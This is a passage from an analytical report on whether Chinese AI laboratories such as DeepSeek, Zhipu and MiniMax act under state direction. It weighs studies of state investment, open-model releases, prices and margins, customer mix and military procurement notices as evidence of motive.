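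It is unclear whether the fund also has a board seat. The DoNews column says the fund is exempt from the rule that outside investors get no board seats, but it also says Liang has 100 per cent of the votes, which can't be right if the fund has a seat. No report mentions a veto. If the fund has special rights, DeepSeek's prospectus for the Shanghai listing should disclose them.

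## Statistical studies of state investment and government contracts

State institutions owned about 5 per cent of DeepSeek in November 2026. Finding out whether that is unusual for a Chinese technology firm, or whether such a stake changes what a firm does, requires comparisons across many firms. Economists have made several, but nearly all their data predate the language-model laboratories. The results describe how Chinese officials and companies have usually dealt with each other, and are only indirect evidence about DeepSeek or Moonshot.

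### Choosing firms or changing them

Suppose a researcher finds that companies with state investors sell more surveillance software than companies without them. Officials may have pushed the companies into surveillance after investing (influence), or they may have invested in companies that already made such software (selection). The sales figures would look the same either way. Companies also choose their investors, and one that hopes to sell to the police has a reason to want a state shareholder.

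Even proof of influence would not show whether the state had directed a firm or only helped it do what it already wanted to do. To tell these apart, a researcher has to know what the firm wanted, which large datasets seldom record.

The cleanest test would be to give money to some firms at random, but nobody appears to have done this with Chinese state investment. Researchers instead look for firms that are alike in everything except how much state help they got.

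### Police data and facial recognition

The most careful of these comparisons, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), covers facial recognition. It uses records on 7,837 Chinese companies in the industry and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A company that analyses street-camera video for the police gains access to huge numbers of faces, which it can use to train its software. For example, an August 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Companies can then reuse what they have built for other customers, such as shops that want to track people around the store.

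The economists wanted to know whether access to police data led to more commercial products. Comparing contract winners with all other firms would not have answered this, because the winners were older, had more capital and had already produced more software. So they compared winners with one another. For 387 firms, the first police contract came from a place with more new surveillance cameras per resident than the median (a data-rich contract). For another 532 it came from a place with fewer (a data-poor contract). Whatever makes a firm attractive to the police, both groups had it. The estimate is then

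effect of extra data = change after a data-rich contract − change after a data-poor contract.

Three years after a data-poor contract, firms had released 5.8 more commercial products than just before it, after allowing for industry-wide trends. After a data-rich contract, the figure was 7.7. The difference, 1.9 products, is about 20 per cent of what the firms had produced before their contracts. The standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The estimated difference was 1.0 after a year, fell to 0.5 after eighteen months, and then rose again.

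Firms that won data-rich contracts were larger on average than the others, but the two groups' output followed similar paths before the contracts, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect the selection of firms that were already pulling ahead. The estimate also barely changed when the economists allowed for each firm's age, capital, earlier funding and earlier output. The effect remained when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most, and when they left out firms that had won contracts in their home provinces. It also remained among subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, and which therefore had less reputation to gain from a new one. These checks don't exclude the possibility that a firm was about to take off and knew which cities had the best data, but its contract would have had to closely coincide with the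 start of its growth.

The timing of government purchases seems to depend partly on events that have little to do with any firm's prospects. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition AI.

The contract study is good evidence of state support. It is also some evidence that the firms had commercial aims, because they turned what they gained from police work into products for private customers. But it has no data on instructions from officials, and Beraja and colleagues say that data contracts could shape innovation whether or not anyone intended this. They inferred firms' access to data from the number of cameras, and they counted products but did not measure profits. The program that sorted products by type of customer was right about 72 per cent of the time.

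The result may not apply to language models, which are trained mostly on text. DeepSeek, for example, would have had little use for police video in 2024.

### Government funds as investors

Contracts buy a service, whereas investment gives the state a share in the company. Much of that investment comes through government guidance funds, which supplied some of Moonshot's public money. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, traces these funds to experiments with public venture capital in the 1980s and gives their usual life as 10 to 20 years. They spread quickly after 2015, down to the county level.

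In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe how a typical fund works. A government agency acts as general partner, so it manages the fund and can veto investments. State-owned companies and banks add money as limited partners. The fund buys shares in companies or, more often, puts money into other funds that do so. Many funds must invest locally, in certain industries, or in companies at a certain stage of growth.

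The economists identified 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital by mid-2023. They tracked the capital through up to four layers of funds and traced over 90 per cent of it to firms that make goods or provide services. About 73 per cent of the money had passed through at least one intermediate fund. In those cases the agency with the veto is at least one step away from the company, which helps explain why a city can own part of a laboratory and have no say in it.

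Between 2000 and 2023 these funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms. The sample defines AI broadly and includes firms whose registered business descriptions mention robotics, automation or big data. Zhipu and MiniMax existed by the end of the period, but a few laboratories like these would hardly affect averages across thousands of firms.

AI made up 23 per cent of the money invested by government funds and 21 per cent of the money invested by private funds. One might expect a larger gap if government funds were carrying out a central plan for AI. The similarity could mean that officials follow the market, or that private investors follow official priorities.

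Government and private funds chose different AI firms. At the time of investment, firms with private backers had produced about three times as much software as firms with government backers. Government funds were also more common, relative to the number of AI firms, in poorer provinces, where private investors were scarce. By the end of 2023, the government-backed firms had increased their software output by around 500 per cent. This was faster growth than the privately backed firms achieved, but it started from a much lower base, and the government-backed firms' total output was still smaller.

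This growth counts against the view that officials simply waste money on friends, but it doesn't show that the money caused the growth. Firms with an investor from their home region had about the same early output as firms with investors from elsewhere, and later produced more. The local fund may have known which founders were good (selection), or it may have helped them later with contracts and permits (influence). This study has no equivalent of the data-poor police contract to separate the two explanations.

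The order of investments raises the same problem. About 71 per cent of the AI firms with both government and private investors received government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund. This suggests that the government's decision to back a firm mattered more to them than the money, especially when the firm had little software to judge it by. They might see an official stake as a sign that the firm is good, or that policy will favour it.

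Private fund managers do not necessarily welcome the state as an investor. *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI, summarises a 2019 experiment by Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu. Fund managers rated profiles of possible investors with randomly varied characteristics. On average they liked investors with government ties less, and managers of the best-performing funds disliked them most. Because the characteristics were randomised, other differences between the investors can't explain the dislike. State money may therefore tend to go to funds with fewer alternatives.

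The funds also have more than one purpose. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* describes how private investors' profits, Beijing's geopolitical ambitions and local leaders' careers are entangled in them, and how the technical nature of the deals makes supervision difficult. A mayor who wants a factory before his next promotion may have little interest in national AI strategy. In Hunan, 58 per cent of the companies that the province's funds backed in the first eleven months of 2025 were local, up from 41 per cent in 2016, according to *湖南省私募股权市场发展报告* (2025), a report by Zerone, a Chinese company that sells investment data.

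### Private owners with state partners

The state also invests well beyond technology. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China*, used the registration records of every Chinese company, about 37.5 million in 2019. They traced each chain of shareholders to its final owners and looked for joint ventures in which a private owner and a state owner each held at least 10 per cent.

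Of the 100 largest private owners, 65 per cent had a joint venture with a state partner, as did 63 per cent of the next 900 and 44 per cent of the 9,000 after that, but only 0.2 per cent of owners outside the top 100,000. Private owners with these direct ties held 15.3 per cent of all registered capital in China. Another 18.2 per cent belonged to owners with indirect ties, meaning that they had a venture with a private owner who had a state partner, or were further along such a chain. An indirect tie can be very remote, and over 1.5 million owners were more than five steps from the state.

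The family behind East Hope, a conglomerate that began in animal feed, is an example of an owner with direct ties to the state. In 2019 the family held at least a tenth of each of 236 companies, owning 210 outright and sharing 14 with state owners. East Hope had a clear business reason to want a state shareholder. One early partner, an aluminium company owned by the city of Sanmenxia, got it into alumina at a time when the government reserved that market for Chinalco, a state company.

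Bai and colleagues think their data count against the opposite reading, that the state has been grabbing control of private business. State owners held only a small part of their partners' businesses, and the share of capital under state control fell between 2000 and 2019. The researchers also note that ties were most common in industries where state firms dominate, as one would expect if private owners wanted a way in. But a government that wanted to supervise its most important industries would look for partners there too. The study doesn't follow owners before and after they gain a state partner, so it can't show whether the partners made them big or officials prefer partners who are already big.

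Under the study's 10 per cent threshold, Liang Wenfeng would not count as directly connected through DeepSeek, because state institutions together hold about 5 per cent of it. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot probably would not either, since the largest of his eighteen public investors holds 7.4 per cent. The comparison is limited because the study could not trace owners through foreign holding companies like those of the young laboratories.

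### Control without ownership

Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argue in *Beyond Ownership* that equity, the measure used in these counts, is not a reasonable measure of how close a Chinese company is to the state. In their view, the state has less control over state-owned companies, and more over private ones, than one would expect from its shareholdings. It collects few or no dividends from many companies it owns, and often fails to get them to carry out its decisions. Large private firms receive subsidies, cultivate officials and help to carry out policy, much as state firms do.

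They explain this by what they call capture, which includes both bribery and alliances in which a firm's fortunes and an official's goals come to depend on each other. A growing firm can stay close to the state and show that it is useful, or keep its distance and risk losing out. In such an alliance, the firm and the official influence each other. Milhaupt and Zheng write that managers of both kinds of company also resist policies that are against their interests, so a firm's closeness to officials does not establish that it obeys them.

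In one of their examples, the Obama administration forced out the chief executive of General Motors in March 2009 by threatening to withhold bailout money. It did not acquire its 60 per cent stake in the company until that June.

They do not claim that ownership is irrelevant, only that it misleads when used alone. Their 2015 argument is legal, and it also faces the selection problem, because firms may grow large by staying close to the state or attract the state's attention by growing large. But if they are even partly right, DeepSeek's 5 per cent is a poor guide to how much control the state has over the company, and even a stake of zero would not have made it independent.

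### How common state money is

State-linked investors supply most of the capital in Chinese private equity, in which funds buy shares mostly in unlisted companies. Citing Zerone, Chen (2026) puts their share at more than 90 per cent in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021, in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. China Money Network's *Beijing's Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China's Innovation Landscape* mistakenly gives the figure of more than 90 per cent for 2022. Zerone's figure for that year was 80 per cent, as Zerone, China Merchants Bank and Cailian Press (2025) reported in *中国私募股权市场出资人解读报告2025*.

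| Year | Capital promised by institutions (billion yuan) | Share from all state-linked investors | Share from government funds and local state capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,071 | 80.3% | 48.9% |
| 2021 | 2,005 | 78.9% | 45.2% |
| 2022 | 1,573 | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| 2023 | 1,536 | 85.7% | 54.9% |
| 2024 | 1,275 | 88.8% | 52.5% |
| 2025 | 1,402 (to November) | Over 90% (full year) | 62.5% (to November) |

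The third column counts every institution that the state controls, including banks and insurers. For example, it includes all of the 52.7 billion yuan that an investment arm of the bank ICBC promised in 2024. The last column is closer to what most people mean by government investment. Both columns measure money that institutions have promised to funds registered in China, so they leave out individuals and probably also foreign funds that invest through the Cayman Islands.

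The state's share rose even though its own commitments fell. State-linked institutions promised about 1.58 trillion yuan in 2021 and 1.13 trillion in 2024, a fall of 28 per cent. Other institutions' commitments fell by 66 per cent, from about 423 billion yuan to 143 billion. The state came to dominate this market largely because private investors withdrew faster than it did.

The figure measures money, not the proportion of start-ups with a state shareholder, so it doesn't show that nine start-ups in ten have one. A few very large commitments can move it. In the first eleven months of 2025, three national investors (the Big Fund, the social security fund and the finance ministry) together promised 256 billion yuan, 18 per cent of the total. But a company that raised money from Chinese funds that year would have had trouble avoiding state money altogether. Four of the five young laboratories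 have state investors, and MiniMax is the one without a figure.

A state investor is weak evidence that the state directs a firm if many independent firms have one too. Suppose that 95 per cent of state-directed firms have a state investor, and that a firm has a 20 per cent chance of being state-directed before anything is known about its investors. If only 10 per cent of independent firms have a state investor, finding one multiplies the odds of state direction by 9.5 and raises the probability to 70 per cent. If 80 per cent of independent firms have one, the odds rise by a factor of 1.19 and the probability reaches only 23 per cent. The 10 and 80 per cent figures are illustrative, because nobody has published the true share for well-funded AI companies.

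### Size, conditions and the newer laboratories

A large state stake is stronger evidence of state control than a very small one because fewer independent firms would have it. A state body with over a third of a laboratory's votes could normally block changes to its articles of association, and one with over half could usually choose the directors. Either stake would stand out from the small, scattered holdings on record in 2026.

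The conditions attached to state money matter at least as much, and only specific ones are useful to an analyst. Local investment rules are now standard in the industry, and they might explain why a company opens an office in Hefei, but not why it publishes its model or cuts its prices. A clause that required the company to train on Huawei chips would be evidence about its choice of chips. An analyst who finds state money should therefore ask whether the investor could have demanded the decision in question.

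No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the economists' comparisons on the language-model laboratories. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines relations between the state and private AI firms, but it is a law paper. WireScreen's survey of five laboratories records their ownership in August 2026 but doesn't cover their later behaviour. Five laboratories are also too few for the methods that worked on hundreds of facial recognition firms.

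DeepSeek allows a rough version of this comparison, because state investors supplied far more of its second funding round than of its first. If DeepSeek now changes its prices, choice of chips or open-weights policy in ways that cost it money, and laboratories without new state investors make no such changes, that would be some evidence of state influence. The comparison would be weak, since DeepSeek also gained a great deal of cash and began planning a stock market listing at about the same time.

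## Open models, prices and customers as evidence of motive

A company risks money when it publishes a model, sets a price or pursues a customer, so these decisions are usually better evidence of its motives than its statements. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees argued that Chinese developers give away some models and charge little for the rest as part of a state plan to make other countries dependent on them.

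### The House report on open models

The inquiry began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and expanded to the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three use Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China announced the results in the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), and the House Homeland Security Committee published the full text. In its fourth finding, the report calls open release "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", backed by state policy and capital. It also says that "the monetization phase has begun".

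In their foreword the chairmen offer this evidence:

- In a directive, the State Council called for open-source AI with "international influence".
- State-academy researchers describe a mix of cheap technology exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".
- Leading developers survive heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.
- New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.
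- Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

Others in Washington read the evidence similarly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) presents China's open development and American laboratories' bet on computing power as "divergent national strategies". In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition.

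The directive shows that the central government wants Chinese open models to spread abroad, but not that any company published a model because of it. The academy researchers' statements are even weaker evidence, since they may have been describing what companies were already doing. The report also finds that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. These reasons for downloading the models don't explain why companies publish them.

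### Commercial reasons to give a model away

In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Stanford researchers Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) set out much of the case that China's open-model developers have commercial motives. They counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models, and concluded that government support had played a substantial role in the models' success but was "not the sole determinant".

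Open weights help a Chinese start-up with no reputation abroad win customers' trust. Airbnb, for example, runs a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, so its customers' messages need not go to Alibaba. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, told Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, that Americans use Chinese models "not because they’re Chinese but because they’re open".

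Open release also suits a company that is short of chips, because people who run the model on their own hardware don't use the developer's. The chip shortage has pushed Chinese laboratories towards designs that activate only part of the network for each word, which are also cheaper for outsiders to run.

Researchers at the laboratories also regard publishing as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community, which presumably helps with hiring too. Once a few strong models are free, rivals find it hard to charge for weaker ones. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute some of the spread of openness to this pressure, citing Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's loudest advocates of closed models until the company released Ernie 4.5 as an open model in June 2025.

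Companies outside China have also released open models, including Meta, OpenAI and Mistral in France, and many Chinese laboratories started by building on Meta's Llama. Chinese companies' open releases can therefore be explained without assuming that officials directed them.

A weakness of the commercial explanation is that developers earn nothing from a download. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House investigators that they had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Meinhardt and colleagues call the long-term viability of these business models uncertain. A company with patient state shareholders could afford to give models away for longer, as Montgomery's argument requires.

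Free models can bring in paying customers. Many developers would rather pay the maker to run a model than run it themselves, and Zhipu's revenue from this business grew more than 27-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. In June it announced that its new flagship, GLM-5.2, would come out under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Stockopedia's *Zhipu AI Hong Kong stock hits 2-week peak on new model launch* reports that the company expected a boost from the release and that its shares rose by as much as 47.7 per cent. Investors may have been responding more to the model than to the licence, but they evidently didn't think publishing the model would ruin the business.

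### Which came first, the releases or the policy

If companies published their models because the state told them to, one would expect the policy to come first.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | The State Council's AI plan lists openness and open source among its basic principles |
| 2022 | Zhipu publishes GLM-130B |
| 2024 | Alibaba publishes Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek publishes V3 in December |
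| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 |
| June 2025 | Baidu publishes Ernie 4.5 |
| July 2025 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K2 |
| August 2025 | The State Council's AI+ initiative calls for open-source projects with international influence |

The wording that the House chairmen quote closely resembles that of the AI+ initiative. The initiative came out seven months after R1 and about three years after GLM-130B, so it can't have caused either release. In its listing document, Zhipu presents the 2022 release of GLM-130B as a company milestone.

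The 2017 plan, an older endorsement that a defender of the chairmen's view could cite, set out only a general principle of sharing between companies, universities and research institutes. Baidu kept its best models closed for years after the plan appeared and suffered no obvious penalty. It changed course five months after R1 and two months before the AI+ initiative, which fits pressure from a rival better than obedience to a directive.

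Officials could also have asked for the releases in private. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of all these companies publishing before the government publicly asked them to is 30 per cent if the state directed them and 90 per cent if they chose commercially. The likelihood ratio is then one third, which lowers a 20 per cent probability of state direction to about 8 per cent. Someone who thinks Chinese officials usually give such instructions in secret would lower it less.

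Companies also release their models in ways that match their businesses. ByteDance, whose Doubao chatbot already has a huge audience, keeps the model behind it closed. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it gains when more people need somewhere to run Qwen. It also has the resources to publish many sizes of model, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu concentrate on one flagship each. A government that ordered open release to win influence abroad would have had good reason to include ByteDance, which knows more about winning foreign users than any other company in China.

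The timing can't show why the models have stayed open since August 2025. An endorsement from the State Council gives a company some protection and a reason to keep its models open. It may also make closing a model awkward, even if the company would now prefer to do so.

### Later licences

Licences became looser in 2025. Alibaba had limited some sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek's V3 had limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Qwen3 and R1, which were better models, had licences that allowed nearly everything. By November 2026 the House chairmen were describing a move back toward stricter licences, with some large users having to negotiate their own terms.

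The chairmen see this as the second stage of a plan in which foreigners first adopt cheap models and then find them expensive to leave. This reasonably describes what may happen to customers, but it is nearly useless as evidence of who made the plan, because software companies have used free products to attract customers since long before China had an AI industry. Chloe Fang, who founded a company that makes image and video models, told Ngai and Leung that Chinese firms use open source as "a global hook" and release better closed models later.

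Stricter terms may even count slightly against the chairmen's theory. Separate agreements bring the company money but deter some foreign users, and a government that wanted the widest possible dependence would probably prefer to keep the models free. The same goes for limits on foreign access, which analysts expected in July, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). Such limits would fit the theory only if Beijing thought enough foreigners were already dependent.

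It is also unclear how much customers depend on the makers of Chinese models. The chairmen compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They say that replacing a model can take months of work, and that tracing every product built on one is harder than finding a radio on a tower. But Huawei's customers needed Huawei for repairs and updates, whereas customers of an open model depend on its maker mainly for improvements. A downloaded model keeps working even if its maker changes the licence for the next version.

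### Three explanations for low prices

In January 2026 Zhipu's coding tool cost as little as 20 yuan (under $3) a month, about a seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Such low prices could come from subsidies, low costs or a price war. The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong that month, help to distinguish between these explanations.

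Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, which for these companies is largely computing. Adjusted losses leave out items such as share-based pay and changes in the value of financial instruments. Zhipu's figures come from Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), and MiniMax's come from Bu Shuqing's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (2026).

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
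|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan | $117 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 2.13 billion yuan | $297 million |
| Net loss | 2.07 billion yuan | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.96 billion yuan | $293 million |
| Adjusted loss per 1 of revenue | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The adjusted figures are the better guide. MiniMax reported a net loss of nearly $1.9 billion for 2025, but its adjusted loss was $251 million. Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* attributes nearly $1.6 billion of the net loss to fair-value losses on financial instruments. These typically arise when a start-up's preferred shares become more valuable, so a rising valuation can produce a large reported loss.

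Both companies had positive gross margins, so on average their customers paid more than it cost to serve them. Their losses came from research. This weakens the claim that they are dumping models abroad below cost, although it doesn't rule out losses on particular products.

Subsidised computing could still be making the margins look better than they are. Zhipu's margin on its pay-per-use business was 24.6 per cent, so for every 100 yuan of revenue it paid 75.4 yuan in direct costs. If public money covered another 24.6 yuan, about a quarter of the full cost, the business would only break even without it. Subsidies do exist, and Ngai and Leung mention cheap land and provinces that halve the electricity costs of some data centres. But electricity normally costs much less than chips, so cheap power alone is unlikely to account for a subsidy that large.

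The evidence for falling costs is better. Zhipu cut its cost of producing a token (a word or piece of a word) by 80 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Phoenix's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026). Its pay-per-use margin had been slightly negative a year earlier. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, told investors in August that its next model should cost about a third as much to run as the current one had at launch. Yan planned to pass on the savings in lower prices and still expected the margin to improve (Liu Xiaojie, *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*, 2026), as a company would if it were cutting prices to sell more.

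Chinese developers also save on research, and American agencies say some of the saving is illegitimate. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The agencies said developers had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded (Chan Ho-him, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The agencies also said the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Knowing about the copying is much less than directing it, and a company that can copy an expensive rival has a strong commercial reason to do so.

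### Price war and losses

A company's accounts can help distinguish a price war from efficiency, because in a price war prices fall at least as fast as costs and margins shrink. There is some sign of this at MiniMax. MiniMax (2026) reported a gross margin of 25.4 per cent for 2025, which works out at about 34 per cent for the second half once the weak first half is excluded. The margin then fell by nearly half, to 17.9 per cent in early 2026. Part of the drop may be due to the company's move from consumer apps to selling access to its models, which uses a lot of computing. Zhipu's overall margin also fell, from 50 to 26.4 per cent, mainly because of a change in what it sells.

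The market is crowded. In May 2024 DeepSeek's cheap V2 model led ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu to cut their prices within weeks. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot among the rivals putting pressure on Zhipu. Chinese businesses are reluctant to pay for software and often write their own. Ngai and Leung put the domestic market at about a quarter the size of the American one. In INSEAD Knowledge's *China's AI Involution*, Ming Liao, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, uses the word *neijuan*, or "involution", which means self-defeating competition. He doubts that China needs so many language models, but expects the survivors to be strong competitors abroad.

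China's leaders have campaigned since 2024 against "involution", or self-defeating competition, mainly in industries such as cars and solar panels, so it would be odd for them to order a price war in AI. But local governments compete to have AI companies of their own, and their subsidies probably keep some weak firms from closing. State support could therefore make the price war worse even if no one in Beijing planned it.

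Large losses are common in the United States too. The Information reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of $7.8 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, or $1.80 for every dollar of revenue. Zhipu's operating loss a year later was 2.15 billion yuan, or 2.25 yuan for every yuan of revenue. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and OpenAI was a far bigger business. Still, American companies lose this much without Chinese state money, so large losses are weak evidence of who is behind a company.

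Who funds the losses is more informative. Eleven cornerstone investors agreed in advance to buy 70 per cent of Zhipu's public offering, and CGTN lists Beijing's state-owned capital among them. MiniMax's backers include Alibaba, the game developer miHoYo and an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. According to WireScreen, MiniMax raised HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) in July 2026 from a share placement and convertible bonds. That would cover three and a half years of losses at the 2026 rate.

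The House chairmen are right that state shareholders help to finance some of these companies. But at the end of August 2026, Zhipu's shares were still worth more than ten times their issue price, despite having fallen about 60 per cent from their June peak. A company in that position can raise money from investors who only want a profit. Falling costs and competition explain most of what the accounts show about prices. Subsidies probably contribute too, but the accounts don't show how much.

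### Zhipu's and MiniMax's customers

Zhipu and MiniMax had very different customers in 2025. Zhipu mostly installed its models on clients' own computers, and many of those clients belonged to the state. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports from the prospectus that 13.6 per cent of this on-premises revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from telecoms companies and a further 29.4 per cent from other public-sector clients. Zhipu's second-largest customer was almost certainly the Ningxia branch of China Telecom, a state operator.

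On-premises work made up 84.8 per cent of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of that year. If the public-sector share was similar in both periods, and if nearly all the telecoms clients were state-owned, then such clients supplied about

0.43 × 0.848 = 0.36,

or 36 per cent of total revenue, before counting any that paid by use.

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the international share of the company's revenue at more than 70 per cent. In the first half of 2025, about 70 per cent of its revenue came from its own apps, such as the video generator Hailuo AI and the character-chat app Talkie. Foreign consumers who use these apps are far removed from the Chinese state.

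The contrast had faded by the middle of 2026.

| Share of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, on-premises installation | 84.8% | 13.5% |
| Zhipu, pay-per-use and cloud | 15.2% | 86.5% |
| MiniMax, its own apps | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| MiniMax, platform and business services | 30.3% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax, outside mainland China | 71.8% | 60.8% |

Zhipu no longer mainly installs software for Chinese institutions, and Graylin's figure of over 60 per cent for the on-premises share of its revenue is out of date. If public bodies still supplied 43 per cent of on-premises revenue, their on-premises spending would have been only about 6 per cent of Zhipu's total revenue. Public bodies may also pay by use, so their full share could be higher. The change seems to have continued after June. Zhipu said that its annualised pay-per-use revenue, which is one month's revenue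 multiplied by twelve, had reached $1.6 billion by the end of August. This implies that Zhipu earned nearly as much in August as in the previous half-year.

Programmers everywhere began paying for AI that writes code, which uses huge numbers of tokens, and both companies pursued that revenue. This is a simpler explanation than orders from officials for why two firms with quite different businesses made the same move together.

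A company risks losing revenue if it upsets its customers, whoever owns it. In 2025 a Chinese official annoyed with Zhipu could have threatened about a third of its revenue without giving the company an order, by having public bodies buy from someone else. That threat now matters less. MiniMax, by contrast, has come to earn a larger share of its revenue in mainland China, where its revenue grew more than fivefold in a year while its foreign revenue roughly tripled. It still earns most of its money from foreign customers, who could leave if they thought it was spying on them. This gives it a strong reason to resist an order that would frighten them, but doesn't give it the legal power to refuse.

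### What the military buys and what it downloads

Military links are the most serious part of the case against these companies, and reports about them often mix up quite different relations.

| Relation | Evidence that would show it | What is on record by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells to the military | A signed contract, a payment or engineers on site | A US allegation that Zhipu worked with the military; a notice seeking GLM models |
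| The military downloads an open model | Use of the model on a military network without a contract with its maker | Notices that name DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models for isolated military networks or servers |
| The military directs the company | An order, followed by a step that the company would not otherwise have taken | Nothing public; the House report describes visits to Zhipu |

The House investigators collected procurement notices, which IANS summarises. In October 2024 the military wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command information system that would support work with Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it asked for comments on a project to use DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to write software and build agents on a network with no internet access. A notice of 2 July called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records,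 and one of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a training range where personnel could practise "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These notices are only requests, and the committees named no live operation involving DeepSeek. A notice also does not show that the developer took part, because a contractor can download open weights and install them without telling anyone.

In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had adapted Meta's Llama for military use. Meta said that its terms forbade this, and the adaptation was not taken as evidence that the PLA controlled Meta. The same reasoning should apply to Moonshot when a notice names its Kimi model, unless there is evidence of a contract with the company or help from its staff.

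The evidence about Zhipu is stronger. According to an annex to the House report, people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees believe the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They inferred from the visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a channel to Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

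If the committees have identified the visitors correctly, the visits are much better evidence of a direct relationship than a procurement notice is. They are consistent with a sale, a request for technical help, an attempt to give orders, or a sales meeting that came to nothing. Zhipu does not appear to have publicly responded to the annex.

An older connection came to light in October 2026. Seyfferth (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report in German, writes that four of Zhipu's founders worked on a research project partly funded by an institute with intelligence ties. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, is the source for those ties. The account is second-hand, and a project's funding is weak evidence of who runs a company that some of its researchers later founded. Still, the connection makes it less likely that Zhipu's people had no contact with the security services.

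Zhipu's decision to let anyone download its newest model is hard to explain if military intelligence directs the company. The House report says that an American developer found the model could build complete cyber exploits, at close to the level of an American model held back five months earlier as too dangerous. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged it the most cyber-capable open model so far. A cyber unit that controlled Zhipu would have had some reason to keep such a model for itself instead of making it available to everyone, including its American counterparts. The unit may have had something better, or may not have minded, so the release weakens the case for military direction without refuting it.

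Selling to the military would not by itself show that the state directs a company. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and few people concluded that the military was setting the companies' prices. A Chinese supplier has less freedom to withdraw because of laws that apply to every company in China, but it can still want the contract for the money. For an American official deciding whether to allow chip exports to Zhipu, it may not matter much whether the company is seeking profit or following direction, since the military benefits either way.

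### The US restriction lists

The US government keeps several lists of Chinese companies for different purposes. Exporters need a licence to send American technology to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Defense Department's Section 1260H list names those the department considers Chinese military companies, and the department limits its own dealings with them. Separate Treasury rules restrict American investment.

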